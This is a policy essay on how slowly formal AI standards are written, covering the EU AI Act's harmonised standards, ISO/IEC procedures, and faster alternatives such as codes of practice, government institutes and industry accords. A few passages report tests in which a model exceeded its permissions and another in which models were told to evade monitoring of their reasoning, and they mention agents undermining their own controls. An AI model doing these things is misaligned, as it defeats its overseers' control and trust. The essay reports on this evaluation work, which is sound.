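JTC 21 had published 18 documents by July 2026, but that number is misleading. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, shows that they include technical reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, while documents on risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, bias and dataset quality were still drafts.

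EN 18286 is a process standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to comply only with Article 17 of the Act, which covers quality management. The company still has to show by other means that its hiring program is accurate enough and that a person can override it.

### Why the standards were late

The first deadline was probably unrealistic. It gave CEN and CENELEC about 23 months, and the EU published the final Act only nine months before it. ISO allows its committees up to 36 months, usually without a legislature rewriting the underlying rules. EN 18286 was approved about 37 months after the Commission's request, slightly less time than ISO/IEC 42001 took. JTC 21 was late for the law but not unusually slow for a standards committee, at least with its first standard.

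European standards have also been late in industries with much more settled technology. Smith's examples include medical devices, machinery and cement, where the revision of one standard has gone on for over a decade.

JTC 21's size made the work harder. Smith says it has hundreds of experts from 35 countries and calls it the largest and most inclusive committee that anyone in the standards community has seen. A large committee can draw on more knowledge but has to answer more comments. In March 2025 the committee issued advice on managing stress from heavy workloads, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8* (2025). A briefing for the Council of the European Union included a request for national bodies to send high-quality comments that reflected a national consensus and to support newly appointed experts, which suggests that some hadn't been doing so.

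The experts also struggled to agree on basic concepts. They had so much difficulty with the word "risk" that the Commission defined it in its amended request as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 6*, 2024). Most committees can't count on an outside authority to settle such disputes.

Smith says that for some of the Act's requirements, the EU asked for standards in areas that had no established practice and no existing international standard. More staff or shorter deadlines would do little to help, because the committee would have to invent a method before standardising it.

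The evidence that lobbying caused the delay is weaker. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the drafting. The Commission replied that the work needs industry's expertise. It also cited a 2025 survey in which civil society groups, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That survey doesn't show who wrote the text, and the Commission has no official figures on whom the experts represent. In November 2026 the Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Even if large companies do dominate the drafting, they may not have slowed it down. They might welcome a later start for their legal duties, but late standards also leave them unsure how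 to comply.

### Which international texts fitted the law

JTC 21 can adopt ISO and IEC texts instead of writing every standard itself. The Commission says European standards rely on international ones where possible. The documents JTC 21 has adopted include ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for describing machine-learning systems, and ISO/IEC TR 24027, a technical report on bias. According to Adam Leon Smith in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, JTC 21 also took up SC 42's draft on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, although it has a European draft on the subject as well.

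The two adopted documents are descriptive. A shared description of machine learning is useful under almost any law because it doesn't specify how much risk a company may impose on other people. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer to addressing that question, and the Commission judged it unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement.

The Commission gave two reasons: the standard and the Act use different concepts of risk, and their management systems have different aims. ISO's risk standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and an organisation largely chooses its own objectives. The Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

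Suppose a company's hiring software wrongly rejects some disabled applicants. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company must assess how the software affects individuals, but it can largely decide for itself which risks are acceptable. The Act requires the company to keep the remaining risk to those applicants acceptable, even if customers never complain and the mistakes cost the company nothing.

EN 18286 follows the law more closely. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* explains that the draft turned Article 17 into specific controls for governance, documentation and evidence, which a company can implement and audit. Developers that already hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates can probably reuse some of their procedures, but the certificates don't give them the presumption of conformity.

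JTC 21 declined to develop two key standards for the Act jointly with ISO and IEC, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). Countries outside Europe therefore had no vote on the text, which made it easier to match the standards to the law. But a company that sells worldwide may need two overlapping management systems. If another country objected under world trade rules, the Commission's two reasons would support the EU's defence.

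### When a standard becomes part of the law

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice changed the status of harmonised standards. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued its supplier over crushed stone that damaged a building. The contract referred to a harmonised standard, and an Irish court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret that standard. The Court said it could, because a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal is part of EU law even though a private organisation wrote it.

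The Court also relied on the Commission's duty to monitor the work in detail and check the final text. The Commission says it then tightened its guidance for officials and its oversight of drafting, and began citing standards in the section of the Official Journal reserved for legislation. Closer checks make a poor standard less likely to gain legal force, but they may also delay harmonised standards, since the Commission now reviews them partly with future lawsuits in mind.

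In the second case, two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, had asked the Commission for free copies of several harmonised standards, including some on toy safety. The Commission refused, to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In March 2024 the Court ruled that the public's interest in reading the law outweighed those interests, and that the Commission had to disclose the standards.

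The Commission reads this ruling narrowly. It holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only once it is cited, so the public has no similar right to see drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. On that reading, the ruling has covered EN 18286 since October 2026 but doesn't cover the draft standard on risk management.

ISO and IEC objected because many European standards contain their text, and they pay for their work partly by selling documents. In late 2024 they sued the Commission in the EU's General Court over its release of such standards. Citation in the Official Journal would give an ISO document more force in Europe than customers could, but because of the rulings, ISO might then lose sales of that document. ISO therefore has a financial reason to keep its texts out of EU law.

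### A powerful text or a delayed law

The EU's experience shows that voluntary standards can influence when binding law applies. Legislators postponed duties across the EU partly because companies did not yet have the standards. The Commission could have written substitute rules, which the Act calls common specifications. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but that it might reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

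The Omnibus will make the law depend even more on standards. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Future of Life Institute's copy of the official text, adds a duty for the Commission to request standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and an older product law, such as the one on medical devices. These standards are supposed to build on the AI Act's own harmonised standards, most of which don't exist yet.

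But this power comes from the Act. Companies waited for JTC 21's standards because citation would shift the burden of proof in their favour. ISO/IEC 42001 already had certified users among the largest technology companies, and the Commission still turned it down. So the case is much better evidence that European standards written at the Commission's request have influence than that international standards do.

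There is also good evidence that slow standards held back the law. The bans and the duties for general-purpose models didn't depend on harmonised standards and started on time, but the high-risk duties, which did depend on them, were delayed. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, names the late standards as one reason complying had become harder than expected.

Its second reason is that member states were late in setting up the authorities and assessment bodies that the Act requires. Politics may have mattered too. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, notes that supporters of the Omnibus spoke of simplification and competitiveness, and argues that the EU only gave itself more time. So legislators might have postponed some duties even if JTC 21 had finished early, but companies would have found it harder to argue that they couldn't prepare.

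The dates are now fixed, so another delay should not happen automatically. If the risk management standard is still a draft in December 2027, companies will have to comply without it. Legal 500 warns them not to count on another extension. Some may count on one anyway, because the EU changed the dates last time less than a week before the deadline.

It is too early to tell whether EN 18286 has made any company more careful. The duty it supports doesn't apply until December 2027, so companies can ignore the standard today without breaking the law.

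The most capable AI models are largely outside this process. As of October 2026, the Commission hadn't requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models. It points their developers to a separate code of practice, which doesn't give a presumption of conformity. JTC 21's standards affect a frontier developer mainly when its model becomes part of a high-risk system, such as another company's hiring program. The Act then requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer will provide so that the other company can comply.

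## Can a standard that takes years to write still fit the technology?

A slow standard can fit the parts of AI that change slowly, such as vocabulary and the steps of a risk assessment. It can't keep up with tests of what the newest models can do, because such a test can stop being useful before a committee finishes voting on it. For most other subjects, whether a slow standard fits depends on how much detail the committee tries to specify.

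### The case against late standards

The strongest form of the objection is that experts can only write standards for systems they understand, and by the time they publish, developers have moved on to different ones. Revising a standard also takes years, so it may never catch up. An outdated standard can also be worse than none, because a company that passes an obsolete test still gets its certificate, its customers stop asking questions, and its lawyers can cite the test in court. If a law depends on the standard, as in the EU, a late standard can also delay the law.

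People who work with the standards bodies accept much of this. ISO and IEC took four to five years to write their AI risk management standard, which Chris Meserole considers far too long, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers that publishes its own guidance, so he has some interest in how that guidance compares with the standards. But a senior official from Singapore, which brings proposals to SC 42, made the same complaint, telling the committee in April 2026 that standard-setting must not move "at a glacial pace", as Galvez reported.

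The usual range of 18 to 36 months does not include the study that can come before a project. The rulebook shared by ISO and IEC, in effect since October 2026, allows a committee to study a subject for 24 months before anybody formally proposes a standard (ISO/IEC, 2026). The project itself can then take 36 months, with one extension of up to 12 more. A standard could therefore take six years to reach its final ballot without missing a deadline.

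Consultation and voting take up many of those months. Members normally have 12 weeks to vote on a proposal, at least eight to comment on the committee draft and 12 to vote on the draft international standard. The final vote takes another six weeks, according to JISC/JSA (2026), a Japanese summary of the new rules. Together these steps take 38 weeks, or almost nine months, not counting the time experts need to write the drafts.

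ISO/IEC 27090, a standard on protecting AI systems from attack, took about four years to produce. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, an ISO and IEC committee on information security began it in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and it came out in October 2026. It gives about a page of advice on each of at least a dozen kinds of attack, such as corrupting a model's training data or stealing the model. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker slips instructions into text that a model reads. Researchers named that attack only in 2022, so the drafters kept up with at least one new threat.

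ISO27001security's *AI security standard 27090*, a commentary written shortly before the standard was published, argues that the text pays too little attention to design flaws, insiders and harm to people outside the organisation that owns the system. It also notes that some of the missing material was predictable in 2022, so those gaps probably have more to do with what the committee chose to cover than with how long it took.

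### A test that lasted 14 months

Tests of what models can do age much faster than advice on security. The hardest tier of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, Tier 4, began with 50 research-level mathematics problems, some of which would take a specialist days. In July 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3% (Wolf, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, 2025). GPT-5 Pro later scored 13% (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4*), and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% (Epoch AI, *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). In September 2026, 14 months after o4-mini's result, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced a score of 97.6%.

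A committee that chose Tier 4 as its test in July 2025 would publish its standard in January 2027 on an 18-month schedule, or in July 2028 on a 36-month schedule. By either date, the test would no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one.

The test would also have contained mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. It corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. Scores from before and after this change aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections are too small to explain a rise from 6.3% to 97.6%. Epoch AI could fix its test by publishing a new version, whereas a standards committee would have needed a formal amendment.

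Tests more closely related to safety than mathematics show the same pattern. ExploitBench measures whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, up from 78.5% for its previous leading cyber model.

Publication delays matter most for content that goes out of date quickly. If something stays useful for L months after the drafters settle on it, and they need another D months to publish, the published version is useful for L − D months, or not at all if D is larger than L. The 14 months in the first row come from Tier 4, and the other lifetimes are invented.

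| Content | Stays useful for | Useful life left after 36 months of drafting | Useful life left after 12 months of drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of test questions | 14 months | None | 2 months |
| Advice on one kind of attack | 48 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| Definitions of basic terms | 120 months | 84 months | 108 months |

Faster drafting triples the useful life of the advice in this example. It makes much less difference to the definitions, which last anyway, and it can't keep the test questions from going out of date. Speeding up committees therefore helps most with material that lasts a few years.

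### The danger of writing rules too early

A committee can't solve the problem just by starting sooner. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it cheaply, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, whole industries depend on it and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this problem, now called the Collingridge dilemma, and recommended decisions that are easy to reverse if they prove wrong.

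Rules about biased AI show how choosing a test early can go wrong. Researchers first worked out how to measure bias in systems that sort people into groups, such as job applicants to interview or reject. A tester can compare how often such a system selects men and women. Roberts and Ziosi point out that many existing standards were written with these systems in mind. But a chatbot mostly produces text, so there may be no selection rate to compare. ISO/IEC TS 12791, a 2024 document on treating unwanted bias, doesn't specifically address language models. If a law had made selection rates the compulsory test for all AI in 2020, developers might now be reporting a number that means little for their main products.

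David Clark, who led the technical design of the internet's protocols for much of the 1980s, argued that a standard has to be written after the burst of research that follows a discovery and before the wave of investment that comes when companies see a market. If a committee starts during the research, it standardises something that nobody understands well. If it waits for the investment, companies have already built their products in different ways and ignore the standard. Clark pictured the research and the investment as two elephants that crush the committee when the gap between them is too short.

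AI has almost no gap between research and investment, because the leading developers do both at the same time, often in the same building. On Clark's account, a committee could easily be too early to know how to write good tests and too late to influence products that already have customers.

### How ISO lost the internet

An ISO standard has lost to a rival in this way before. In 1977 ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of rules for connecting computers from different manufacturers. It published the general model in 1984 and spent years more on the detailed protocols. Meanwhile, researchers funded by the US Defense Department had developed a rival set, TCP/IP. Their network, ARPANET, switched to it on 1 January 1983. Universities could get TCP/IP with a popular version of the Unix operating system, and engineers could try it on a working network.

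Governments backed OSI anyway. From 1990, US federal agencies had to ask for it when they bought network equipment. But OSI had arrived late, and many agencies kept using TCP/IP, which already worked. The government dropped the requirement in 1995.

Roberts and Ziosi doubt that the OSI case applies to AI safety, because OSI was a network standard that competed to make computers compatible. AI developers don't need to match each other's risk procedures, so they can still adopt a safety standard that arrives second.

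However, the same difference makes delay more dangerous. While ISO worked on OSI, engineers who needed a network used TCP/IP, because they couldn't connect their computers without some common protocol. A developer can sell a model without any common safety standard, so if a formal standard is late, there may be no other standard in its place. Roberts and Ziosi think the formal bodies can still help supply the outside pressure that safety standards need, because governments already rely on these bodies, which have established certification procedures.

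One lesson from OSI that does apply to AI is that a committee can write a better safety standard if developers have already tested the practice on real models, even though this means starting later. TCP/IP's designers similarly tested their ideas on a real network before much of the world depended on them.

### What 50 standards experts concluded

The most detailed study of the problem is Roberts and Ziosi's, on harmful bias in large language models. They interviewed people who write standards, people at competing organisations, and people in government and business who use the standards. They wanted this mix because standards-makers have an interest in more standards. As one interviewee said of some colleagues, "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO". Interviews were also the best source because there is no public record of which companies adopt which standards,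 and little information about who drafts them.

The interviewees generally agreed that international standards could do something to make language models fairer. They also described four obstacles:

- Companies have weak reasons to adopt the standards, and many feel overwhelmed by similar documents from other organisations. A certificate for a model may also lose its value soon after an auditor issues it, because developers keep changing their models.
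- Fairness depends on values, while standards committees are used to settling technical disputes. Under an American rule of thumb, hiring may be discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most favoured group's. An employer that interviews 50% of men and 35% of women would fail, because 35 is only 70% of 50. But one interviewee warned that using a standard based on this rule would be illegal in Britain.
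- Civil society groups, small companies and poorer countries often lack the money and time to take part.
- The technology changes quickly, and experts haven't agreed on what a fair language model would be, which makes consensus hard to reach.

Some of these obstacles make others worse. Several interviewees thought that efforts to include more people had slowed the work. Some newcomers couldn't attend consistently, and others reopened questions that the committee had almost settled. A committee that wants to be both faster and more representative may have to compromise on both.

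Roberts and Ziosi considered and rejected two options: replacing the formal bodies, as happened with internet standards, and making them much faster. They would prefer ISO and similar bodies to handle "trailing-edge" matters, such as well-established problems and general management practices, while more agile organisations write the detailed tests for "leading-edge" ones. Unlike a shipping container standard, which can give all the dimensions a manufacturer needs, an AI standard might only be able to tell a developer to evaluate its model, and leave the choice of evaluation to somebody else.

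ISO funded the study through a research grant. This doesn't seem to have softened the conclusion, which gives ISO a role, but a smaller one than it might want. The choice of case is a bigger limitation, and Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge that it doesn't represent every issue. People disagree far more about fairness than about whether models should be protected from theft, so conflicting values are probably a smaller obstacle for some safety problems, though the slow pace of standards is an obstacle for all of them.

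Singapore's officials disagree with the main recommendation. At the April meeting, another of them argued that standards "can no longer follow mature markets" and had to develop alongside new technologies, because early standards give small companies the confidence to innovate. Much of the disagreement is about whether a committee can write an early standard that is general enough to still apply to the next model but specific enough to change what a developer does.

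### Which frontier risks are settled enough

A risk is suited to a slow standards committee if developers largely agree on how to deal with it and their approach is likely to still work for the next generation of models. Few of the risks from the most capable models clearly meet both conditions.

Model theft comes closest to being a problem that a slow standard can address. Companies protected valuable files long before AI, with access controls, encryption and logs of who opened what, and those methods don't depend on how capable the model is. ISO/IEC 27090's guidance on model theft could therefore still be useful after four years of drafting.

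Developers also agree on the outline of risk management. In Digital Watch's *Setting the Rules* (2026), the transcript of a panel in India that February, Meserole said frontier developers were converging on good practices that were ready to become formal standards. But their thresholds still differ, so a committee could standardise the steps but not the point at which a developer must stop.

How to keep a model within its instructions is much less settled. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. Its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the usual safeguards, attacked something outside the authorised target 48% of the time. The newer GPT-6 Astra never did. That result is encouraging, but after just one new release, a developer can no longer use the test to show that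 its next model is better still.

Safeguards can become less effective over time, just as tests can. Developers look for signs of misconduct in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. When OpenAI told its models to evade this monitoring, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI says this is because the newer model has more control over what it writes on simple tasks and needs fewer written steps. The model still seems to have trouble hiding the reasoning it needs for complex tasks, so the safeguard hasn't failed. But a standard instructing developers to rely on this monitoring, with no way to check that it still worked, could have given them false confidence within one model generation.

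### Ways to save time, and what they cost

The usual reply to the objection that standards arrive too late is that process standards age slowly. On the panel in India, Meserole argued that a good procedure for finding and evaluating risks can outlast a particular model, though the evaluations inside it need regular updates. He gave ISO/IEC 42001 as an example. That durability comes with less precision, since the standard sets no level of safety for a model to reach. Procedures can also go out of date. One that schedules the risk assessment just before a public release will miss the danger from a system that the developer has already used internally for months.

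A committee could keep more precision by standardising how to build a test instead of the test itself. OpenAI worried that its models might have seen ExploitBench's older software weaknesses during training, so it made a new version from weaknesses discovered in the previous three months. A standard could require every tester to use recent material, keep the questions secret and report how many attempts the model had. These requirements would still apply after the questions had changed several times. But results from different years would be harder to compare, and testers would have more freedom to choose easy questions.

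Singapore's proposed standard on benchmarking and red teaming mainly covers methods of this kind. In February 2026, Lee Wan Sie, who works on AI policy for Singapore's government, said she hoped to get it through the ISO process within a year, though in her experience the process takes a while.

Committees can also revise a standard after publication. Under the new rules, each standard has a stability date, and users can expect it to stay the same until then. Before that date, the committee must decide whether to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw the standard, and should consider whether it is out of date, as JISC/JSA explain. An early stability date would follow Collingridge's advice to keep decisions reversible. But a revision is a new project with its own drafts and ballots. Frequent changes also force companies to rewrite their procedures, and a law or contract that names a particular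 edition may keep the old text in force.

ISO and IEC have tried to speed up the procedure. Their head offices now automatically cancel a project that hasn't reached the approval stage after 36 months, unless it has an extension. ISO/IEC 42001 might have needed an extension, since its final ballot opened about six weeks after that limit. The rulebook also requires committees to cancel or change a project that would finish so late that the market would adopt something else first, roughly as happened with OSI.

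Strict deadlines have drawbacks. ISO27001security's *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, by a long-time member of the committee behind ISO/IEC 27090, predicts that some standards will be less polished because experts won't have time to resolve every comment. It also expects fewer ambitious projects and warns that a country that dislikes a draft could raise side issues until time runs out. A committee's chair can save at least eight weeks by skipping the committee draft stage, but that is the main stage at which national bodies comment on the technical content.

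Two other routes skip more of the work. In the fast-track procedure, an existing document goes to a vote of all members without the usual working and committee drafts (ISO/IEC, *Options for development of a project*, 2012). Outside organisations can also write "publicly available specifications" and submit them for approval. Roberts and Ziosi consider both routes still too slow for AI, and they worry that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get what they want.

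The best-known fast-track dispute supports that worry. Microsoft's file format for Office documents entered the procedure as a text of about 6,000 pages. Members had to judge it in months, when a committee might otherwise have spent years writing it. The format failed its first ballot in 2007 and passed after changes in 2008. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela then appealed, but ISO and IEC rejected the appeals.

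A committee can publish a working draft early as a technical specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard. Users can then report what doesn't work. But a regulator or customer may be reluctant to rely on a text that hasn't been through the full procedure.

### Drafts written before the committee starts

NIST is trying to speed up standards development by doing some of the work before the formal procedure begins. It collects advice from a wide range of people, writes a detailed "zero draft" and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. It aims to bring in experts who wouldn't normally join a committee and to help the committee agree sooner.

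NIST launched the pilot in March 2025, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches Pilot Project to Propel AI Innovation, Accelerate Standards Development* (2025). It released the first public draft, on documenting AI models and datasets, in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). That took about 16 months, all before the start of ISO's 36-month period. SC 42 took about ten months to go from its advisory group to an approved project for ISO/IEC 42001. A zero draft will therefore save time overall only if it makes the later stages considerably shorter. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's work on AI standards, presents this as an open question in *AI Standards Zero Drafts*.

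The savings may also be largest where speed matters least, because NIST looks for topics that are mature enough to standardise and have scientific research behind them. Its other pilot draft, on testing AI systems, was still an outline in late July 2026. It will offer a general framework rather than concentrate on particular test methods, which go out of date fastest. NIST also expects standards bodies to change its drafts, so a developer that adopts one early may have to adjust later. The wider consultation could still be worth the effort if it produces better standards.

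### How much lateness matters for different subjects

Even vocabulary needs some updating. Kshitij Bathla of the Bureau of Indian Standards told the panel in India that SC 42 began by defining AI, moved on to generative AI and was now discussing AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. But a new definition of an agent doesn't make the older definition of training data wrong, so the committee can add to its vocabulary piece by piece.

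Lee named incident reporting as a good candidate for standardisation but said the work was in its "very, very early days". Basic facts such as the date, the system involved and the harm will probably matter however models change. Delay is a particular problem here because researchers can't later compare incidents that companies recorded in incompatible ways or never recorded.

The table gives a rough judgement for each subject.

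| Subject | What a slow committee can fix now | How badly lateness hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Basic terms, with additions for new kinds of system | Slightly, because old definitions mostly stay useful |
| Risk process | Who is responsible, which steps to follow and what to record | Slightly for the steps, but badly for thresholds that nobody has agreed on |
| Incident reporting | The basic facts that every report should contain | Moderately, because nobody can recover records that companies never kept |
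| Capability tests | How to design, run and report a test | Moderately for methods, and so badly for fixed questions that the test may be useless on publication |
| Safeguards during training | Access controls, records and checks that a safeguard still works | Very badly for specific techniques, because a new model may defeat them |

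## Would faster bodies outside the formal system do better?

Faster bodies already do better than ISO and IEC at giving detailed advice on testing and controlling the newest models. They are worse at getting rivals, foreign governments and small companies to accept their rules, and most of them can't make a developer comply. The main exception is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is backed by law.

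### What industry groups have written

The Frontier Model Forum, which Meserole directs, lets developers share information about systems that few outsiders have seen. Its *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) is the third in a series of technical reports on putting safety frameworks into practice. It covers measures such as user monitoring and classifiers, which are programs that detect dangerous requests or answers. The Forum's *Issue Brief* on security recommends combining ordinary protections, such as security policies and locked buildings, with measures designed for frontier models.

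Nobody audits a member against these reports, and outsiders have no vote on them. A customer can ask a supplier for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but no such certificate exists for the Forum's advice. Its influence depends on whether engineers at the member companies find it useful.

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities known for its tests of computing speed, does check results. It formed a group on AI safety in late 2023 and released version 1.0 of AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chatbots, about 14 months later. The benchmark sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm. Software evaluates the answers, and the chatbot gets one of five grades from "poor" to "excellent". MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers can't train their models on them.

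Most of the grades depend on how a chatbot compares with a set of reference models. A chatbot can earn a "good" by giving about as many unsafe answers as the reference models do, which doesn't show that it is safe enough. The benchmark also covers only what a chatbot writes, so it doesn't test whether an AI agent might evade its developer's control.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code took just over nine months to write, from September 2024 to July 2025, although it came out ten weeks after its legal deadline. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments took part. That is more people than JTC 21 has, but the code's drafters didn't need a consensus. Thirteen independent experts chosen by the European Commission led the work, collected comments on three drafts and decided what to change.

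The code's safety chapter applies to the most capable models. A developer that signs it must set criteria for acceptable risk and may continue developing or releasing a model only if the model meets them. ISO/IEC 42001 has no such rule. But under the code, each developer chooses its own criteria and has to justify them, so two companies could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models.

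Signatories must also make someone responsible for assuring the board that the company manages the risks properly. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) examines how a company's own auditors could do this. Internal audit is already normal at banks and listed companies, so the drafters could use an established practice here.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to everybody who sells one in the EU. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it must show that it complies in some other way. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a company that breaks these duties up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $100 billion, the maximum would be $3 billion,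 compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53.

### Government institutes

Several governments have set up institutes that run their own tests on the newest models. The British AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) is a plan for working with developers and others on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. The institute argues that AI's progress has outpaced several existing practices, and that risks now appear while companies are still developing their systems. It doesn't intend to impose requirements on developers. This work could help with systems that only a developer's staff use, because companies face little pressure from customers over those systems.

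Its American counterpart is a centre within NIST, formerly called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

In October, CAISSI and two US security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine the controls on them during training or testing. The practices include notifying the government and confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The agencies issued them about five months after NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May.

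CAISSI is seeking comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. The comment period lasts 90 days, slightly longer than ISO's twelve-week ballot on a draft international standard. NIST saves time mainly because it can revise and publish the document without a series of votes by other countries.

The institutes' weakness is that they depend on others for money and access. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the British institute has £360 million in government backing, while CAISSI has about $10 million in funding this year. The figures may cover different periods, but CAISSI is clearly the smaller operation.

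Britain's testing institute gets models through voluntary agreements, and most leading developers are American. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* recounts earlier reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until a US review was complete. Britain later announced that it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Its AI minister said countries that rely on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Without access, the institute couldn't keep its advice on new models up to date.

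Cooperation between countries takes time even without ISO's procedure. An international network of these institutes, founded in 2024, has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, at least 18 months after it began. ISO allows about as long for its quickest ordinary projects.

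### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want to create a more powerful body than the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September 2026 that the three were working on one, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called in July for an American organisation, funded mostly by industry, that would test the most powerful systems before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers.

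Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. SAFA would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but the companies haven't specified its enforcement powers (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

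Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had wanted federal backing, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the Trump administration. 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, links the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

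Without federal backing, SAFA is much weaker than FINRA. Most American firms that sell securities to the public must by law belong to FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. FINRA can fine or expel a broker, and expulsion usually ends the broker's business with the public. A developer expelled from SAFA could keep selling its models unless customers, insurers or governments objected, so SAFA's rules would need the same outside pressure as an ISO standard.

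Critics disagree about what is wrong with the plan. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. Zuckerberg opposes common safety rules from any public or private body and thinks each company should be responsible for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. He accused the big American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

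Gomez's concern is reasonable because SAFA would help decide which models need evaluation. 李 reports that Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, are not expected to be in the first round. They might have to meet the standards later, once their models became capable enough. If they did not help write the rules, the three competitors that did could choose tests that suited their own products.

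### The White House accord

On 29 September, five days after The Information's report appeared, Meta and Nvidia joined Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX in signing a separate plan, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Meta and Nvidia had been among the companies that resisted common rules. The accord is voluntary and has four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee.

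The companies agreed on dates in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold the first meeting of its board committee. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

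That is much faster than the formal system, in which Britain took two years to accredit its first certification body for ISO/IEC 42001, but the accord is also much less precise. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it sets neither a common auditor nor a single testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Until they do, each company's auditor could use a different set of rules.

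Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, the firm that audited IBM, also sees a gap here and asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026). Schellman sells accredited audits, so she has a financial interest in the answer, but accreditation does give the formal system a way to check auditors. SC 42's standard for certification bodies could help an outside auditor show that it is competent to assess a company's management, but not that it can tell whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

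The table compares these sources of rules with SC 42's best-known standard.

| Source and subject | Who writes it | Time taken | Who checks compliance | Outsiders' say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
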